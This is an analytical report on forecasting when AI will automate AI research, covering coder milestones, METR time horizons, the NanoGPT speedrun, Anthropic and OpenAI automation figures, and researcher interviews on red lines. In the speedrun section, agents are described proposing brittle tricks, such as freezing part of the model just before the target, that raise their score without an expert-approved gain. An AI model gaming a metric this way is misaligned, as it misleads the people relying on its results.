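Superhuman coding is appealing as a breakpoint partly because testing an AI system on a programming task doesn't require an estimate of r. The idea comes from forecasters who expect AI to master programming before the rest of AI research and think research will then go several times as fast.

### How forecasters define the milestone

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a series of milestones for AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years. A "superhuman coder" does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best programmer and finishes tasks 30 times as fast. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies at that speed as it has human researchers. Coding includes building and running experiments but not deciding which ones to run. A "superhuman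 AI researcher" matches the best human researcher at the whole job and meets the same requirements for speed and number of copies.

The two forecasters' group, the AI Futures Project, has since adopted a less demanding milestone, the "automated coder", which drops the 30-fold requirements. *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as a system that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The system must get as much coding done as the company's human programmers would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power and no human programmers. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same idea as the point where the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

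A company that prefers AI alone to people alone might still do best with both, because people could remain better at some coding tasks. The automated coder could therefore arrive before AI surpasses people at every coding task.

### Where the speed-ups come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a superhuman coder would make AI software improve five times as fast as it would without AI. They assume that writing code becomes about 100 times as fast, while waiting for experiments and discussing the results take almost as long as before. If nothing else changed, a fivefold speed-up would require coding to fill about 81% of a project's time. They instead expect most of the gain to come from using plentiful programming labour to get more out of the chips.

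| Change in how the company works | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|
| Putting most of the chips behind one project at a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Losing fewer experiments to bugs and idle chips | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

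Multiplying these ranges gives about 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the result to 5 and call it "just a guess". They lower it partly because a similar calculation for the superhuman AI researcher gives a speed-up of 417, which they find too high to believe.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for the superhuman researcher is 25, which they take from surveys. They first imagine that every researcher works 30 times as fast on the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that having only a tenth of their computing power would cut their pace to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 40% for researchers at leading companies, who depend more on chips, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thirty times 22% is roughly a sevenfold speed-up.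 They multiply this by 3 because there are also 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 because every worker is as good as the best, and by about a half because the workers are so alike, which gives 26.

A second survey, of five current and former employees of leading AI companies, leads to an estimate of 24. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because both use the same factor of 2.5, which came from asking eight acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The estimates are useful for understanding how the forecasters reason, but they are much too uncertain to support a safety threshold of five.

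### Whether mastering code would change how research works

Coding makes up a large part of AI research, and it suits AI better than choosing experiments does because it gives quick feedback. AI could also replace a whole coding staff at once, because a company can copy a trained model onto as many chips as it can spare.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect superhuman coders to change how companies divide their chips among projects. A team that is busy writing code has little use for more chips, so companies run several projects at once. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's example, giving a team all of the company's chips instead of a fifth of them makes its project only about 1.5 times as fast. With a superhuman coder, the same increase would make the project about five times as fast, so it would make sense for the company to give all its chips to its best idea for a while.

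This change would come gradually, with no jump when AI passes the best human programmer, even though it looks like a change in kind. The 1.5-fold figure is for a project that spends 58% of its time on coding and 42% on experiments. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, getting five times as many chips speeds the project up 2.2-fold. The gain is 3.4-fold when coding is ten times as fast and 4.7-fold when it is a hundred times as fast.

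An AI that has mastered coding also leaves people to choose the experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this skill "research taste", which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its December 2025 model, automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but further improvements in coding matter less as the company runs short of chips to test ideas. Further acceleration then depends mainly on taste. With median settings and no improvement except in taste, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last, even after full automation. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. On this model, superhuman coding would probably not be enough to start a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed supply of chips.

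Superhuman coding could still be an important warning. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With the speed-up from AI, their simulation puts the gap at about four months, and four forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put it at about seven months. A government that waited for superhuman coding before writing its rules would have very little time.

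There may be no gap between superhuman coding and the full automation of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, because it is hard to guess which skills will be difficult for AI. The two milestones would arrive together if coding turned out to be the last skill to reach human level.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

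Forecasters have relied on METR's time horizon more than on any other test result to predict automated coding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each AI system's results. The curve gives the system's chance of success at every task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

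Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

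The limit comes from the shortage of long tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks METR has, there is little evidence of where it would start to fail. The curve then has to extend beyond the data, and a few results can move its 50% point far. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay experts for days or weeks of work on each one. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR might have almost given up measuring horizons.

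The horizon has other weaknesses. He notes that METR seems to have used more highly skilled people for the longer tasks, so part of the difference between short and long tasks may reflect who did them. The curve-fitting can also give a model a shorter horizon after it gets better at some tasks.

It is also unclear how long a time horizon an AI system would need to count as an automated coder. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month, at an 80% success rate, would be enough, or whether it might have to be 100 years. His median requirement was three years until early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut it to one. At the four-month doubling time he uses, that change brings the milestone only about six months closer. Going from a one-month horizon to a 100-year horizon would take about three and a half years at the same rate.

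An AI system that beat people at coding tasks of every length would, in principle, have an infinite horizon, which is the natural end of the scale. Horizons might therefore rise sharply as systems approached this milestone. But METR's tasks only go up to about 16 hours, and it would need much longer ones to tell such a rise from steady growth.

### Optimising code for training models

Short optimisation tasks provide the strongest evidence of superhuman ability. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic says Claude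 has become superhuman at this part of research.

That description is fair for this task and this amount of human time. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it does not represent a gain in real training. A human baseline of four to eight hours also does not show what a team of specialists could do in a month.

METR (2026) tried a harder version of the same test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that people had already worked on for almost two years and that produced the Muon training method. Contestants have cut the time needed to train a small language model on eight chips from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents as of April 2026.

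METR's measure is the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. As the apple-picking model predicts, agents have tended to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. A higher expenditure horizon means that an agent outperforms people up to a larger budget.

To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8% of the training time. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

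Six AI models then tried on their own to beat the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 and last up to five days, with 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

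| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Expenditure horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that assumption changes the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, so the exact dollar figure is a poor basis for a rule. But the modest size of the improvements doesn't depend on the human cost. People have put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest, and METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had minimal effect on its progress.

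The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' work and judged about 70% of their ideas good enough to include. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how training data reaches the chips. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs", which would be less useful for other models. The agents also proposed brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target.

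The test may be unfair to agents in some ways. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its software let the agents run too many. However, METR thinks cheaper experiments probably wouldn't have raised the largest improvement the agents could find. Also, the starting record already included improvements by AI, so some easy gains were gone. The choice of models matters more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which came out after the models in the study. The results therefore show what AI could do in the first half of 2026.

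The 52-fold speed-up and the 1.5% improvement differ mostly because the problems differ. Anthropic's task starts with code that leaves a lot of room for improvement, while the contest starts after skilled people have found most of the obvious changes. Research at a leading AI company probably includes both kinds of problem. An AI system can therefore be far better than people at speeding up new code and still contribute little to code that experts have been improving for years.

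### Trials with programmers, and the forecasts that use them

Tests of agents working alone do not show how much AI helps the people who use it. In METR's randomised trial from 2025, experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI, although they believed it made them faster. The trial used much weaker systems than today's, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about relying on people's own estimates.

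Later measurements point to a benefit but differ on its size. A more recent METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Surveys give higher figures, including a gain of about twofold in METR's survey and fourfold as reported by Anthropic's staff. Epoch AI found signs of a benefit in the public record of work on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but had to rely on AI models to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. It does not claim that AI caused the change.

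The AI Futures Project now gives this kind of evidence the most weight in its forecasts. In a simple version of its method, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI makes coding twice as fast today and that this doubling takes five months. The speed-up would then be threefold after five months, fivefold after ten and ninefold after fifteen. He expects an automated coder when the speed-up reaches about twentyfold. These figures are for coding alone, while the fivefold speed-up in AI 2027 is for AI software progress as a whole.

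| Assumption | Time until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median estimates | 21 months |
| AI makes coding only 1.2 times as fast today | 33 months |
| AI makes coding 4 times as fast today | 13 months |
| The doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 months |
| The automated coder requires a 32-fold speed-up | 25 months |

Disagreement about today's speed-up therefore makes a difference of about 20 months. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's survey figures are hard to compare, because the earlier one is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is an average from a different survey. Taken at face value, the rise from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months would be a doubling time of two months. Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate partly because researchers he respects think progress has been slower.

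The group's forecasts have moved back and forth since AI 2027.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines model, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how time horizons grow |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| Lifland, before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
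| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% chance by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

The group moved its forecasts much later in December 2025, mostly because it corrected its model. It had ignored diminishing returns to software research and had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026 because of faster growth in METR's time horizons and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for an automated coder. In August it reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. The forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdowns.

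METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's earlier reliance on time horizons. One setting in the AI Futures Model controls whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, and changing it could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a serious weakness and now combines time horizons with coding speed-ups and a third method based on AI companies' revenue. All three give similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But its members chose the inputs by judgement and concede that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

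### Research judgement

Superhuman coding would not leave people with the most important part of research if AI had already matched them at choosing experiments. Anthropic tested this skill with 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher took a wrong turn. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person chose better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

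Anthropic had chosen moments when the person did badly. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is a sign of progress, but the 20% result shows that handing every decision to Claude would often replace a good choice with one that was no better.

Agents have also carried out whole projects. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model well using only a weaker model's supervision. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the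 result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Agents look weaker when their work is judged by experts instead of scored automatically. According to METR, the changes that the NanoGPT contest's maintainer would accept made up only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and about 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected one change from each model as a brittle optimisation. A review of two models' work on one problem can't show how common this is, but it shows that an agent can improve its score with changes an expert would not keep.

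Newer models may be closing the gap. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. Halstead takes this as a reason to expect the automated coder sooner, because AI that is close to human level at taste is probably close at coding too. However, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, OpenAI's latest generation of models, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people complete in hours or days. Debugging is a basic part of building experiments, so AI may reach human level at some kinds of research judgement before it masters coding.

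### One crossing or many

The test results suggest that AI passes human level one skill at a time, and even within one skill there may be no single point at which it does so. On METR's central estimate, Claude Opus 4.8 is better value than a person in the NanoGPT contest with a budget of $2,000 but worse value with a budget of $5,000. Calling it superhuman or subhuman at this task therefore makes sense only for a stated budget.

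METR notes that the budget would stop mattering if agents stayed ahead of people however much each side spent. The two curves would then never cross, so there would be no expenditure horizon. METR suggests that if this held across all of frontier AI research, it would count as automation by many existing definitions. That would be a more natural breakpoint than a particular speed-up, but agents would probably reach it on some problems long before others. This breakpoint also applies only to problems with a measurable score.

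Skill, speed and low cost may also arrive at different times. METR estimates that the 1.5% improvement by Claude Opus 4.8 would have taken a person about 24 hours of work and cost about $3,750. The agent's run cost up to $10,000 and lasted up to five days. Better software for running experiments could shorten the run considerably, but the agent was nowhere near 30 times as fast as a person. On Anthropic's task, by contrast, a model can do far better than a person can in a working day.

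Another difficulty is that the numbers in the definition depend on the company as well as the AI system. If a company doubled its stock of chips, 5% of them could run twice as many copies, and a system that had fallen short might immediately become a superhuman coder. If the company then doubled its research staff, it would need twice as many copies, and the same system might no longer qualify.

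## Company measurements and researchers' accounts: whether a break has appeared

Tests measure what AI systems can do on tasks that somebody has chosen and scored. Only the companies can measure how much these systems contribute to real AI research, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on it. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent work. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of whether progress at Anthropic had sped up.

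### Counting code

The best-known figure is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company can attribute to Claude. It passed 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because automatic generators rather than people produced some of the remaining lines.

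Engineers are also merging more code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

These are visible changes in trend, but they are changes in the quantity of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Claude's share could also reach 80% without people writing any less code than before, because a fifth of eight times as much code is 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Much of Claude's code may therefore be additional, rather than a replacement for code that people used to write.

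Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to it for that long, so the fixes did not bring its next model four years closer.

### Anthropic's automation index

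In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and Anthropic rated its work from internal records such as Slack messages.

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
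| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than collaborating | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | Roughly two thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None in any measured area |

The share that Claude leads was below 1% in February 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the share was near zero at the start of the year, which is consistent with the February figure.

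Steady progress could produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, even though such a rise looks like a break. Suppose that research tasks vary in difficulty along a bell curve and that AI ability rises at a constant rate. Few tasks lie at the easy end of the curve, so the share of tasks that AI leads barely moves at first. It then rises quickly as AI reaches the tasks of middling difficulty, without any change in the underlying process, and levels off when only the hardest remain. If the share goes from 1% to 26% in six months, the same constant rate would take it to about 85% in another six, and it would have been about 0.003% six months before the start. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because nobody knows how difficulty varies across AI research.

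The result also depends on where the scale draws the line between "collaborates" and "leads". A slightly better model could move a large category of work from AL3 to AL4 while the people involved notice only that they give fewer instructions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for drawing that line and that using AI systems to evaluate work AI produced carries a risk.

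The index is still more informative than a count of code, because it covers other parts of research and distinguishes tasks Claude helps with from tasks it leads. It doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, or whether the tasks Claude leads are the ones that delay the next model.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announces that, by its own measurements, it has reached this goal.

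The agents still need substantial help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The sample excludes tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may well be the vaguer ones. "Intern" fits a system that needs this much supervision, although a strict reading of the milestone would require the system to finish most such tasks unsupervised.

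By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent per researcher, running day and night, would supply three for each human workday. The ratio doesn't measure how much an agent gets done in an hour, so it doesn't show that agents now do three quarters of the research.

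OpenAI had also reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI rose a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth rate is high mainly because the starting share was so small, and it cannot continue for another six months.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence comes from researchers' behavior. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the traffic. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This is modest evidence that agents have relieved at least one bottleneck, but unlike a survey, it doesn't rely on people's guesses about how much time AI saved them.

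The agents have made much less progress in deciding what to do. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, using a classification from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

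### How much faster people say they work

In a survey, people can report directly how much more they get done, which code counts and running hours don't measure. Anthropic's survey figures have risen quickly.

| Period | Who answered | Reported gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, using Claude Mythos Preview | 4-fold (median) |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos 5 | About 6-fold |
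| October 2026 | Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model | About 12-fold (average) |

The two later figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which attributes the twelvefold figure to informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives twelvefold as the upper end of the answers, not the average. A METR survey earlier in 2026 found a gain of only about twofold.

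Respondents to the March poll compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. This wording is meant to exclude the optional work that inflates counts of code. The comparison is hard to make, though, because few people at Anthropic still do these projects without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold.

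METR has been more critical of such surveys. METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such gains. METR later judged the October polls to be very weak evidence too, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

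The polls make it likely that AI now helps more than it did in March, but they don't show by how much. The rise from fourfold to twelvefold would be a real tripling if people exaggerated by the same proportion each time and the polls were otherwise comparable. But the polls differ in their respondents, their questions and whether the result is a median or an average.

### Why the pace of progress can lag behind

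Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not measure how much the whole company has sped up. Amdahl's law explains part of the gap. At Anthropic, for example, human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The company now has Claude check every proposed change first, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Staff also come up with far more new projects and tools than Anthropic can pursue.

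Chips can hold research back in the same way. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly, so it can't credit the whole rise to AI. That month, OpenAI also restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the decline. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips limited research more than ideas or programming did.

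Research also tends to get harder, so some of the extra work from AI may prevent a slowdown rather than speed up progress.

The growth models can be used to estimate the size of the gap. Forethought's median assumption is that doubling parallel research raises the pace of progress by about 23%. A fourfold gain in research labour would then make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain about 2.1 times as fast. This comparison is rough, because making each person faster is different from hiring more people, and the 23% figure is a judgement. On these figures, though, staff could be right about a twelvefold gain even if their company's progress had only doubled.

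### Whether progress at Anthropic has sped up

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff and had access to data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. According to Infobae, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

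The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and compared it with the growth rate since. A ratio of 1.9 means that a year of recent progress equals nearly two years at the old rate. Other estimates differ.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, reports the lowest of Anthropic's own recent estimates, which appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a system card is the document on abilities and risks that accompanies a new model). The figure for all developers comes from a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

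| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | thezvi |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | The Indian Express |
| METR, overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3–3 plausible) | Infobae |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |

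The unreleased models explain why METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's. They also matter for judging whether the rate of progress changed, since a single unusually good model can raise an index without changing how fast it grows afterwards. According to thezvi, Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Claude Mythos in an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer internal models don't fit that reading, because their scores kept climbing quickly after the step.

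There is only about a year of data after October 2025, and the case for a lasting change depends heavily on a few recent models. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Three good models in a row are better evidence than one, but the run could still end.

The ratio of 1.9 depends as much on the starting rate as on the recent one, and METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate would have been 20% higher, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. The lower figure for all developers raises a similar doubt. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers: Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The first would mean that part of the measured acceleration isn't real.

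The index could also mislead because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. AI systems help most with research on such tasks, so capabilities in general may have sped up less than the index has. Cunningham and colleagues expected such narrow acceleration to come first.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research, but calls this number very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and without AI Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

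Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's text, and METR reports that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. His agreement is some evidence for those conclusions, since Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower progress and the company has reasons not to want this result. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

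### What kind of change this would be

A doubled rate would be the most important change in trend that anyone has yet found in the data on research automation, but it would not be full automation. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

It also does not establish that progress has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, although that growth did not speed up. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion, which changed several times during its work.

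The finding weakens the case for treating full automation as the only event that matters. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do everything. If the November estimate is right, that acceleration happened while Claude led only about a quarter of the work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold on the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, goes further and says that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration appears to have been crossed already. McCandlish has promised an analysis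 from Anthropic that will cover where the company stands against its policy.

The people best placed to judge do not clearly agree on whether the break has already happened, and nothing in the company's daily work seems to have marked it. A twofold speed-up is large enough to matter but too gradual to be obvious as it happens.

### Where researchers expect the character of research to change

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They covered what the researchers thought automation would look like and whether they expected it to be self-reinforcing. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies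 and non-profit organisations.

The sample can show what reasons researchers give, but not how common each view is in the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and about one in seven took part. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before nearly all the progress that METR measured.

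Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first makes researchers faster, then handles parts of a project while people direct it, and finally runs the whole research cycle. These stages differ in who does what, but not necessarily in speed. One researcher at a leading company imagined a fivefold gain in coding speed as an example of the first stage and a three- to fivefold gain for the second.

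After that, their predictions diverged. One participant from a leading company expected a definite threshold, which they called a "bootstrapping level", at which an AI system can evaluate its own answers well enough to improve without human judgement. Human time would then no longer be one of the main limits on progress. Another participant in the same group of company researchers rejected the idea that self-improvement is missing today and will start working one day, and expected a much more gradual change.

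Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. But two of them thought that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling the good ones from the bad. That is close to the bootstrapping level, and it would make the ability to judge research a better candidate for a break than the ability to write code.

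Academics were more likely to expect major obstacles, while most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path. The company researchers attributed the difference to having seen earlier objections fail first-hand, though some also mentioned that strong believers often leave academia to join these companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate. These explanations can all be true, and the interviews are not enough to separate them.

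Participants named a wide range of milestones that would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, and several people mentioned METR's time horizon, including the date when it reaches 40 hours. Others proposed a model that writes 10,000 correct lines of code, an AI system that trains a small language model entirely on its own, or one that invents a new training method and shows that it works at scale. One participant suggested a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have already passed that milestone according to the October polls, but METR estimates that the company's progress has only doubled.

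### Whether they agree on a line

Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They did not agree on a red line, which Field and colleagues defined as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

Supporters and opponents both saw a problem in choosing the red line. A forecasting researcher argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the intelligence explosion people fear. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a system could reach it without posing the danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger much better, but nobody knows exactly how to test for it, and one participant pointed out that even ordinary AI software includes some automatic optimisation.

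One former company researcher also worried about timing, because a line set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless when it was needed. A researcher at a leading company expected that AI might reach any threshold chosen in the near term and that reaching it would turn out not to be "that big of a deal". METR's judgement that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, even if they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, fits that prediction so far. It doesn't settle the argument, because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives.

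Another former company researcher compared a red line to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple rule leads to mistakes that a well-informed person would avoid, but it is harder to get around by argument. Its trustworthiness depends on others being able to see how it is applied, and participants expected this to become harder. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view thought companies would keep their best research systems to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

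Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency. They most often proposed requiring companies to report how far they have automated their research, and giving outsiders more knowledge of the systems companies use internally. Five preferred such measures to fixed limits, often without being asked to compare the two. One of the five wanted governments to keep watching and decide as events unfold. Governments would then not have to name the breakpoint in advance, but somebody would have to recognise it in time.

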